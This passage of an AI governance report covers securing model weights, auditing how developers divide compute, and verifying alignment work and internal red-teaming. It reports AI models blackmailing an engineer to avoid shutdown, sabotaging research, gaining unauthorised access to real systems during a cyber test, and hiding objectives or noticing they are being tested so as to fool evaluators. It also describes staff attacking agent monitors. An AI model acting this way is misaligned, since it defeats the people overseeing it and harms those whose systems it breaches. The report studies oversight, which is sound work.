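Operators who break the conditions can lose their approval and be refused further chips. Inspectors can check most of the conditions on site, and the six-month test makes transfer time a legal standard. For the 2-terabyte model, the threshold is 127 kilobytes per second, 40 times the rate in RAND's SL4 example. The text is unclear on whether the test applies to the full weights or a compressed copy, which a thief could extract at the same rate in six and a half weeks.

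The rule set similar conditions for the weights themselves. An exporter using one of the rule's licence exceptions had to ensure that the weights would be stored in a facility with the required protections, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

The conditions were never properly tested. Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025 and some of the security requirements from 15 January 2026, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Days before the first date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in late August 2026, but the conditions remain useful mainly as a draft for future rules.

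A narrower rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026 and made it easier to get licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants must describe the physical security of the place receiving the chips, and a US laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves. If the recipient rents out computing power, the applicant must also verify that the recipient will not pass on weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users, or without the bureau's permission.

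These terms are much harder to check after the sale. The laboratory examines the chips before export, and a written description of a building's security may be out of date by the time the chips arrive. The rule on passing on weights relies on the buyer's promise, because the buyer can copy the files without leaving any trace on the hardware.

Cloud contracts can extend the same conditions to developers who rent their chips. The cloud provider controls the building, the machines and the cables, while the developer decides which of its employees can use the weights. A regulator could therefore require developers to keep covered models only with providers that have a current security attestation, under contracts that give inspectors access and bind subcontractors to the same conditions. Ordinary cloud services may not suit the strictest levels. RAND suspected that SL4 would need a more specialised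 service, with at least a separate room for each developer's machines.

### Why nobody can prove that no copy has left

An inspection can show that security controls work today, but the weights may have been stolen before the controls were installed or by a route that nobody has found. Harack and colleagues describe the burden of proof for negative claims, such as the claim that no theft has occurred, as asymmetric. One stolen file found elsewhere would prove a theft, but no number of clean inspections can rule one out. There is also ample time for a theft between inspections, since an assessor may visit once a year and an ordinary data-centre link can transfer the 2-terabyte model in 27 minutes.

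Monitoring only partly reduces the uncertainty. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most capable groups go undetected for years. Some companies plant fake weights that trigger an alarm when opened, but many of RAND's experts considered such traps ineffective, and even if no alarm goes off, a thief may have taken the real weights.

A physical limit on outgoing data is the best partial answer, because it also restricts how much could already have left. Suppose the 2-terabyte model has been behind a limit of 100 gigabytes a year since its training began, and six months after training an inspector finds the device, the cabling and the seals untouched. If training took three months, at most 75 gigabytes can have left through the network. That is less than 4% of the full weights, or 15% of a compressed copy, and legitimate traffic will have used up some of it. But the calculation covers only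 this site's network, so it does not rule out that someone carried out a drive or copied a backup stored elsewhere.

If the developer learns of a theft, it can remove chips from the approved list and change its keys. This stops further copying, but a copy the thief has already decrypted will still run on any suitable hardware. NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to need commercial data centres, where legal demands to take a model down have some effect. A thief who runs a few copies on privately owned chips would be much harder to reach.

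## Checking how a developer divides its compute

A developer could guard its weights perfectly and still use most of its chips to develop a more capable successor. Proposals to "pace" AI, meaning to delay the arrival of a given level of capability, often try to limit that work. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has settled what pacing would mean or how to enforce it.

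In November 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among research, customers and other uses, and that outside auditors check the reports (*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland, 2026). A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how a company could do this. The UN Scientific Advisory Board had already given the idea some official support by listing compute allocation among the things that verifiers could check now or soon.

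### From job logs to published shares

Dean and Larsen's method has six parts:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For research jobs it also records the code, the data and any AI agent that started the job. For jobs that run a model, it records which model and how many tokens.
2. It converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours.
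3. It classifies each job as capabilities work or not. AI does some of the sorting and people do the rest.
4. It estimates idle time, which includes spare machines, breakdowns and new racks not yet in service.
5. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, conversion ratios and likely error. It also describes about 30 non-capabilities projects, picked at random with larger projects more likely to come up.
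6. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The conversion in the second step can change the result by several percentage points. Suppose a company serves customers on 50,000 H100s and does its research on 50,000 newer chips. If each newer chip counts as two H100s, research takes 67% of the compute. If each counts as 1.5, research takes 60%, even though the company is running the same jobs. The ratio also depends on the work, because a newer chip's speed advantage over an H100 may be much larger for some jobs than for others. Publishing the ratios at least lets outsiders see which ones the company chose.

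Idle time needs checking because a company could hide work in time it reports as idle. In a fleet of 100,000 H100s, 7% of a month's chip time would be enough for a training run above the EU's threshold. An idle chip draws much less power than a busy one, so the power and current monitors designed to find unregistered training would also help check reports of idle time.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where false reporting carries a penalty. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then move to financial disclosures or a direct legal duty. They expect executives who are liable for the numbers to investigate their own companies more thoroughly.

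### What a 20% cap would free

Dean and Larsen illustrate the disclosure with an example company. The version on the AI Futures Project's blog (Larsen and Dean, 2026) also shows how the company might divide its compute under a 20% cap on capabilities work.

| Use of compute | No cap | 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
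| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to 100% only if the customer work that feeds into training is separate from the rest. In that case, capabilities work takes 66% of compute without a cap, and the cap frees 46 percentage points. Customers get 32 of these, and safeguards and non-capabilities research get 7 each, so the company could earn money from most of the chips it took away from capabilities work.

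It is harder to say how much this would slow progress. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow "takeoff", the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development, about sixfold (80% range 3.5 to 8). Going from 66% to 20% is a 3.3-fold cut, which would slow takeoff about 2.5-fold if the effect scales smoothly. In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute, so the same cut would slow research only 1.8-fold.

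Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this delay probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more lasting policy in place.

A limit set as a share of a company's compute also allows more compute as the company buys chips. If total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, then after about ten months 20% of the fleet provides as much compute as 66% did at the start. A fixed amount, by contrast, becomes a smaller share as the total grows. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the alignment of superintelligent AI, spread over four years. At the same growth rate, an amount equal to 20% of a company's compute would be only 1.25% of the company's total two years later. An auditor therefore has to report the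 total as well as the shares.

Ordinary financial accounts provide a rough check on the whole disclosure. Gan cites a frontier developer whose 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Spending is not the same as chip-hours, but if that company reported that half of its compute was serving customers, it would need to explain the discrepancy.

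### Rules that could use the accounts

This kind of accounting could also be used for rules other than research caps. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed minimum shares of 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes, which would leave at most 5% for capabilities. Lifland adds approval before training runs and delays before a company uses a new model internally. An auditor would have to look for different things under each rule.

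| Rule | What the auditor has to check | Must the auditor separate safety from capabilities work? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20% for capabilities research | What every large job was for | Yes |
| At least 25% for safety research | What the safety jobs did | Yes, unless the company publishes the work |
| At least 70% for outside customers | That the customers are real and the company does not train on the results | No |
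| Approval before large training runs | That no large run is missing from the log | No |
| A wait before a new model assists AI research | Which model each internal job used, and for what | Only if safety work is exempt |

How much compute a minimum safety share requires depends heavily on what it is a share of. Gan notes that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. At the company in Dean and Larsen's example, research of all kinds takes 68% of compute, so a third of that would be about 23% of the total. The company's non-capabilities research takes 4% of the total.

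Gan also considers whether the compute for extra safety research should come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from capabilities research delays better models. If customers could use all the compute that research eventually releases, then in Gan's model it is better to take it from research once research has more than 64% of the total. The example company's research share is 66%, just above that threshold.

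Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports the waiting period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, as part of a wider outline for legislation. Once a company had a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

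Dean and Larsen's log would help an auditor check this. The auditor could pick a research job, find the agent that started it, look up which model the agent ran on, and compare the date with the end of the waiting period. But a company might get the same help through its public service, or use a competitor's newest model. Researchers could also ask the restricted model for advice and write the code themselves. Asking for advice would take so little compute that it could easily go unnoticed among permitted uses, such as testing.

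In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) projects how much delay such rules would cause. The figures are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. The first two rows assume that the wait applies throughout takeoff.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
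| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By comparison, Lifland's model suggests that postponing one run of pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued. Lifland thinks the delay would be slightly longer than that.

The AI Futures Project had earlier suggested a nine-month waiting period. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps on research compute as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more of its effect later.

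### Does nearly every rule need this accounting?

Lifland argues that almost any rule for slowing AI development, short of switching chips off, depends on verified accounts of how compute is used. Such a rule has to restrict an input to development, such as training runs, experiments or the use of AI researchers. Even a rule that only requires safeguards needs a way to stop the work when they are missing. A company can get around any of these restrictions by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The auditor therefore has to confirm that the monitored chips are doing what the company reports and that no other chips are in use.

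An auditor who confirms that a new model is absent from 90% of a company's clusters would learn very little, because the remaining 10% could run many copies of it.

Limits on measured capability seem to avoid the need to account for how a developer divides its compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and weighing the method's advantages and drawbacks.

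An auditor could measure a model's loss without asking what share of compute went to research. But the company might have a better model that it hasn't shown the auditor, and ruling that out requires a search for unlogged training. Kaplan points out that loss also leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. A company could keep making its models more capable that way without changing their pretraining loss.

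Lifland's argument is weaker as a case for full accounts that classify compute by purpose. Approving training runs requires a complete list of large jobs, but not a decision about which experiments count as safety research. A cap on chip ownership would also slow development without these accounts. The AI Futures Project thought that whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to verify compute shares if penalties were harsh enough, although it preferred auditors with extensive access inside the company. Lifland reports medium confidence in the argument, which seems about right.

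Lifland has a separate reason for wanting research caps, which do need classified accounts. If a government delays training runs while research continues, the company builds up a "software overhang" of unused improvements. A rival state could steal them during the delay, and the company could apply them all at once when training is approved, causing a sudden jump in capability. The estimate that a six-week training delay gains only two or three days is consistent with this concern, but it comes from the same group's model and isn't independent evidence.

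### Pressure to cheat

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method would be robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that voluntarily publishes how it divides its compute has little to gain from faking the figures, but a company under a binding cap could do extra research by mislabelling jobs. They worry most about computing done outside the company and capabilities work labelled as something else, partly because both can happen without anyone deciding to deceive. There could also be a conspiracy that the company's leaders don't know about.

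Computing done outside the developer is hard to check because the log doesn't record it. A supplier could use its own chips to generate and grade millions of practice problems, then sell the results to the developer as training data. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. An auditor could look for such purchases in a company's invoices and contracts, but informal exchanges would be harder to find.

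Some customer work is also partly hidden from the auditor. Developers promise certain customers not to keep their data, so the log for those customers contains the number of tokens but no transcript. A developer could set up a friendly firm as one of these customers and have it do research. The auditor might notice that the customer was unusually large or paid too little, but could not read its requests to the model.

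Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were trying hard to cheat. Nobody has yet run the system under those conditions, and Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

How much a 6% error matters depends on the rule. If it means six percentage points of all compute, then under a 20% cap, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%, nearly a third more than the cap allows. A regulator could correct for this by setting the cap at 14%. It couldn't do so under the August proposal, which leaves only 5% for capabilities, because the error is larger than the whole allowance.

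Enforcing a rule that requires approval before training takes even more accurate measurement. With a 6% error, a regulator could enforce a fairly tight research cap but still miss an unapproved run above the European threshold, because ruling out such a run in a fleet of 100,000 H100s requires accounting for more than 96% of each month's chip time. For the approval rule, the auditor would do better to look for the run itself, using network taps or snapshots of weights, than to add up the shares of compute.

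### When research is both safety and capabilities work

Classifying compute as safety or capabilities work would be difficult even if developers kept honest logs, because the same experiment can advance both. For example, if researchers find a way to make a model follow instructions more reliably, the model is safer because it is less likely to do something its users didn't want. It is also a better product, and probably a better assistant for the company's AI research.

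Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They admit they have no precise definition, but argue that the exact wording matters little as long as companies cannot make large capability gains with compute that isn't counted as capabilities work.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to draw the boundary more precisely. They want a definition to meet three criteria: restricting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially, companies should not be able to escape the restriction by redescribing what they do, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how it applies. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three, but they propose exemptions so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety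 and outsiders can use the models.

When it is unclear whether something is capabilities work, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They would not worry much about activities that use very little compute. If auditors found the exemption for narrow safety work too hard to judge, they would consider removing it.

A broad definition is harder to cheat but could discourage useful research. Under a 20% cap, the project on following instructions would compete for chips with projects whose only purpose is a stronger model. A company under commercial pressure might well drop it in favour of safety research that has no effect on its products. Some of the most useful safety work trains the company's best models to behave differently, and this kind of work is the most likely to count against the cap.

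Publishing descriptions of 30 randomly chosen projects would help find mislabelled work, but only if readers could recognise it. Suppose 10% of the compute in the non-capabilities category went to capabilities research. A sample of 30, weighted by compute, would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If reviewers recognised such a project from its description only one time in five, the chance of detecting any mislabelling would fall to 45%. A larger sample would raise that chance, but it wouldn't settle honest disagreements about what a project was for.

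The AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish their safety research so that auditors do not have to judge whether it is really safety research or capabilities research. A company that used its safety compute to make its models more capable would fund the research itself and share the benefits with every competitor. The auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published its code and results.

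This would work less well for research on a company's newest models, because publishing the code could reveal how those models work. To keep this secret, the company might do its safety research on older or simpler systems, where the findings could be less useful. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions. It would start with a minimum share of around 5%, so that little would be lost if all of it went to capabilities, and raise the minimum to perhaps 25% once the arrangement seemed to be working.

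Another option is to limit a larger category that is easier to identify. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on all the compute a company uses for research and development. Requiring a high minimum share of compute for outside customers would have a similar effect. In both cases the auditor wouldn't have to separate safety research from capabilities research, but the two would compete for the remaining compute. A government could reduce this problem by also setting a minimum for published safety work.

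A single company that slows down voluntarily has an easier task. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that it could define the pause in terms of its own teams and existing projects. It could, for example, stop the teams that train frontier models and let the others continue. But competitors with different teams could not simply adopt this definition, and a regulator could not rely on it if the company was free to rename or reorganise its teams.

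Even when the categories are settled, a verified safety share shows only how much compute a developer used for safety research. A company that repeated one uninformative safety experiment for a year on a quarter of its chips would have a correctly verified share of 25%. In Gan's baseline scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research early in takeoff lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, but that result rests on an assumption about how much useful knowledge the extra compute produces. An auditor cannot test that assumption by adding up chip-hours.

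## The quality of alignment work

The value of safety compute depends on the quality of a developer's alignment work, which is the research and training meant to make a model pursue what its developers intend. A verifier with good enough records of chip use could confirm many of the steps a developer took, but not whether the resulting model will behave well in untested situations.

### What alignment work leaves behind

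Alignment work includes training and testing. According to *Alignment*, the web page of Anthropic's alignment team, some of its researchers develop methods, datasets and practice environments for making Claude models helpful, honest and harmless, while others test whether the models stay that way in a broad range of circumstances.

A developer can fine-tune a model on conversations that show good behaviour, reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, or train the model on documents and stories about how a well-behaved AI thinks and acts. If the developer keeps training transcripts of the kind Shavit proposed, a verifier could confirm that the developer carried out a required step on the right model with the required data. Shavit expects such monitoring to also reveal details such as the fraction of training steps that used reinforcement learning.

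Chips could eventually certify some facts about a model's training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes signed certificates for properties of a training dataset. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes similar certificates for models in use, which could confirm that the developer followed given rules in training them.

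An auditor can also check how much compute went to alignment, but alignment training can take very little. One of the most effective datasets described below contains 3 million tokens. Training the 405-billion-parameter Llama model on that many tokens would take about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or five hours on a single H100 at 40% utilisation, compared with 26 million chip-hours for the original training run. Finding a good dataset takes many experiments, but these can be small too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to correct faults in a model, and each training attempt took about half an hour on one chip.

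Developers may not know precisely how much compute they use for safety. Gan mentions one company's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute, but that estimate is based on best-effort labels covering a single week.

### Two developers with identical records

Suppose developers A and B each own 100,000 H100s, train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and use 20% of their compute for safety research. Auditors confirm these figures. Both models take the same approved safety tests in a secure enclave, and each misbehaves in 1% of cases. Customers then use the models as agents in banks, hospitals and software companies, in situations unlike any in the tests, where A's model still misbehaves 1% of the time but B's misbehaves 20% of the time.

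The regulator could not have detected the problem from any compute record, because the chips performed the same number of operations, the auditors put the jobs in the same categories, and the signed test results matched. B might not have cheated, since its researchers may have sincerely believed that their training worked.

Something close to this has happened within Anthropic. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 out of this behaviour. They measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They also ran an automated audit of its behaviour in other situations.

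The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on cases like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could reach it by unethical means, and the training used about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined to do so. This helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its values. The most efficient dataset was quite different from the test and consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice.

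| Training added to Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like cases in which the AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases in which it also reasons about its values | 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Models trained on the last two datasets scored the same on the test but behaved differently outside it. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the broader audit, while the model trained on advice did best there. A regulator who judged effort by spending would have preferred the less effective model, because its dataset was 28 times as large.

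Two released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like cases, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this training, and its blackmail rate was also near zero. But in situations very different from Sonnet 4.5's training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

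Identical alignment training can affect models differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a "model spec", a description of how a developer wants its model to behave, and then gave them the same alignment fine-tuning. Models trained on documents about different specs could end up with different values. A verifier who inspected only the fine-tuning would have found no difference between them.

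The problem seems to be common. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Real incidents also suggest this. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models, running without their cyber safeguards for a test, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these cases and the AISI incident partly to poor operational security. It also attributes them to two alignment problems the company had already described in reports on its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

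An inspector could tell from a full training transcript that A and B used different data, which chip-hours can't show. But the inspector would still have to know which data works. All 10,000 transcripts that barely helped Sonnet 4 showed an AI behaving well, so an inspector reading them would probably have approved every one. For the advice dataset, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and act. When they skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate rose from 1% to 19%, though the dilemmas were the same. They say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work better than others.

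### Requiring particular methods

One reply is to make developers use methods that experts already trust. Shavit suggested requiring safety training, such as "Helpful and Harmless" fine-tuning, for any model that would otherwise pose a severe accident risk. Developers might avoid such training because of its upfront cost. Shavit argued that once they had all been required to pay it, they might prefer to use the safer model, and none would have to fear that a competitor was secretly skipping the training.

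A verifier could check this rule well from training transcripts, which would also show any later training that might have removed the safeguards. Baker and colleagues point out that when a model is open to misuse, tests of the public product may not reveal whether someone trained its safeguards away or the safeguards were never good enough. A verified training history could show whether someone trained them away.

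Trusted alignment methods become outdated. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of its alignment data consisted of ordinary chats in which the model used no tools. This had been enough for chatbots, but Kutasov and colleagues think the lack of tool use in the data largely explains why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail when it acted as an agent. Those models would probably have complied with a 2023 law requiring helpful and harmless fine-tuning. Anthropic later improved the training partly by adding descriptions of tools to the chats, even when the model didn't need them, which a legislator is unlikely to have thought to require.

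Regulators could update the required methods each year, and developers could add better ones. This would take little extra chip time. But a company that had met the legal standard would have less reason to look for better methods, and old training might sometimes work against new training. The details that matter most may also be too fine to write into a rule. For example, a law could require training on ethical advice, but it would be hard to specify how well Claude had to rewrite each answer.

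A narrower procedural rule, requiring developers to disclose any training on cases that resemble the official tests, looks more promising. A verifier with access to the training data could search for such cases, and evaluators could then give less weight to the affected scores. Among Anthropic's released models, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, so a regulator with this information would have known to treat their low blackmail rates with caution. An outright ban on such training would go too far. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a particular trick for getting past a model's safeguards.

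### Requiring results

A regulator could instead set a standard for the model's behaviour and let the developer choose the method. This avoids writing today's methods into law, but enforcement then depends entirely on the evaluations.

If a model behaves well in all of 500 tests, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.6%, but only in situations like those tested. Suppose developers A and B both have models that pass, but in unfamiliar situations A's model fails about 1% of the time and B's about 20%. B's model could pass many more tests of the same kind, but a hundred tests in unfamiliar situations would easily distinguish the two. The regulator would have to keep inventing new kinds of situation, however, because developers can learn what a test measures even if an enclave keeps the exact questions secret.

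Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has a given ability, or set limits on bias, but cannot show that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing gives the same answers as a model that never had one. Evaluation awareness makes such concealment more plausible. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, agreements and other governance instruments and concluded that these increasingly call for evidence that behavioural tests cannot provide and that outside testers cannot currently supply.

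Results are better for faults that researchers can measure. Chen and colleagues had AI agents correct ten of them, including deception and flattery, by training directly against public benchmarks. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits conducted as longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

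This shows that training against a test does not always produce a narrow result. But the fixes only had to carry over from one test of deception to another, which is a shorter step than from blackmail scenarios to misconduct in general. Chen and colleagues chose faults with good benchmarks partly because some alignment problems, such as how to supervise a model whose work people cannot reliably judge, have none. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which describes the same project, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". An outcome rule could therefore cover deception on known tests long before it could cover alignment as a whole.

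### Requiring a safety case

A third kind of rule would require each developer to make its own safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular use. A safety case for using a model inside the company might not justify releasing it to the public.

Scher and Thiergart consider how an international agreement could rely on safety cases. The developer would submit its case along with a plan covering the model's design, its training data, the tests during training, the filters in use and the permitted uses. An international body would approve or reject the case. Verifiers would then check that the developer followed it:

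- They would repeat parts of the training to confirm that it matched the plan, and use secure enclaves to confirm the test results.
- They would re-run the experiments cited in the case or rely on a tamper-proof log of them.
- Developers would keep the weights in a few secure places, where verifiers could confirm that the promised filters and monitors were running.
- A separate search would look for AI development outside any approved case.

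Developers would have reasons to depart from an approved plan, since the monitoring might be expensive and the approved uses might exclude profitable ones. For example, Scher and Thiergart describe a model approved only for AI development, which its owner could not use to run a pharmaceutical company. They expect verifying that developers follow the plan to work once the technology is ready. Until then, it would need much more intrusive access, such as inspectors reading the developer's code.

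Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that following a poor safety case would not make a model safe. Safety cases are likely to combine four types of argument, and chip records are not enough to verify any of them.

| Argument | What compute oversight could confirm | What experts would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe | The right model took the stated tests | Whether the tests drew out its full abilities |
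| Control: safeguards would stop it | The safeguards ran on all its work | Whether the model could get around them |
| Trustworthiness: it could cause a catastrophe but would not | The stated training took place | Whether its good behaviour extends to new situations |
| Deference: trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe | Which advisers gave which answers | Whether the advisers deserve that trust |

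Developers A and B could submit the same argument that their systems are trustworthy, with the same evidence. Early safety cases have mostly argued instead that a system lacks a dangerous ability, which avoids this problem. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes a suggestion that safety cases could, in the short term, use evaluations to show this. It also mentions a sketch of such a case for cyberattacks, which AISI published with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group.

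That argument would be hard to make for a model like Mythos 5, whose unauthorised actions in a cyber test reached real organisations. As models become more capable, developers will have to rely more on control and trustworthiness. Control is easier to verify than trustworthiness because it depends less on what the model would choose to do. A regulator unsure about the quality of a developer's alignment work could therefore require a control argument for as long as the safeguards were strong enough to contain the model.

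Expert approval also needs political support. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required outside parties to determine whether models were safe. Seth and Sankarapu point out that its successor, SB 53, dropped this requirement.

### What better measurement would make checkable

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help tell A's model from B's. One interpretability tool, the linear probe, is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the numbers a model computes. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also describe a contest in which teams with interpretability tools did much better at finding a model's hidden objective than a team without access to its training data.

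Such tools have already changed the result of an alignment evaluation on a real model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Anthropic's researchers adjusted the internals of Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware of being tested. An evaluator looking only at the original model's answers would have measured no misaligned behaviour, but after the adjustment the measured rate was about 8%.

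If experts agreed on a probe and an acceptable result, regulators could set a measurable rule for part of the quality of alignment work. A secure enclave could run the probe and sign the result. But if one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about ten false alarms for every real case it caught, so an alarm would serve better as a reason to investigate than as proof of a violation. The probe might also miss kinds of deception absent from its training examples.

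Sceptics can also point out that Google DeepMind's team has given up its more ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models in favour of practical problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic. Even Seth and Sankarapu, who want regulators to use evidence from inside models, say that interpretability is not yet mature enough to suffice on its own. The need for interpretability is also growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for an outside reader to check.

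Progress in aligning current models may also not predict progress with later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues find their results encouraging, but they tested mainly small and medium-sized models and do not know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable.

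Comparing a model before and after alignment training seems the most natural way to combine interpretability with compute oversight, and Seth and Sankarapu recommend it as one kind of evidence. Researchers would look for signs that the training had changed how the model handles ethical choices in general, rather than only its response to familiar scenarios. They would need genuine copies of the weights from both stages and an accurate record of the data used in between, both of which training transcripts could supply. There is not yet an agreed method for judging from this evidence how far the change will generalize.

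## Honest internal red-teaming and reporting

When alignment training fails, the developer's own staff are usually best placed to notice first. They can test the model months before release, with its safeguards off and with access to its training records. Regulators therefore depend on internal red-teaming and on developers reporting honestly what they find. Oversight of compute helps very little here, because red-teaming uses little compute, and about the same amount whether or not it is done honestly.

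### How a company looks for faults in its own model

A red-teaming exercise usually starts with a specific worry, for example that the model will sabotage code it is asked to write. Staff build scenarios that give the model an opportunity to do this and run them thousands of times, often with a second AI playing the user. Another AI sorts the transcripts, and people read the suspicious ones. The team works out whether each bad result reflects a real tendency or a flaw in the test, and writes a report. Managers then decide whether to retrain the model, add safeguards or release it anyway, and the company publishes a shorter version of the report.

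Very few people can do useful work of this kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, lists two such exercises on its *Updates* page. In the first, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In the second, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

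A company can fail to be honest by stopping its tests too early, because it can still truthfully report that it tested the model. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 5,000. A team that runs 500 conversations has a 10% chance of seeing it, and a team that runs 10,000 has an 86% chance.

A developer can also leave out results or describe them too generously. METR (2026) found a small example in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the company's model. Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's size and framing, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

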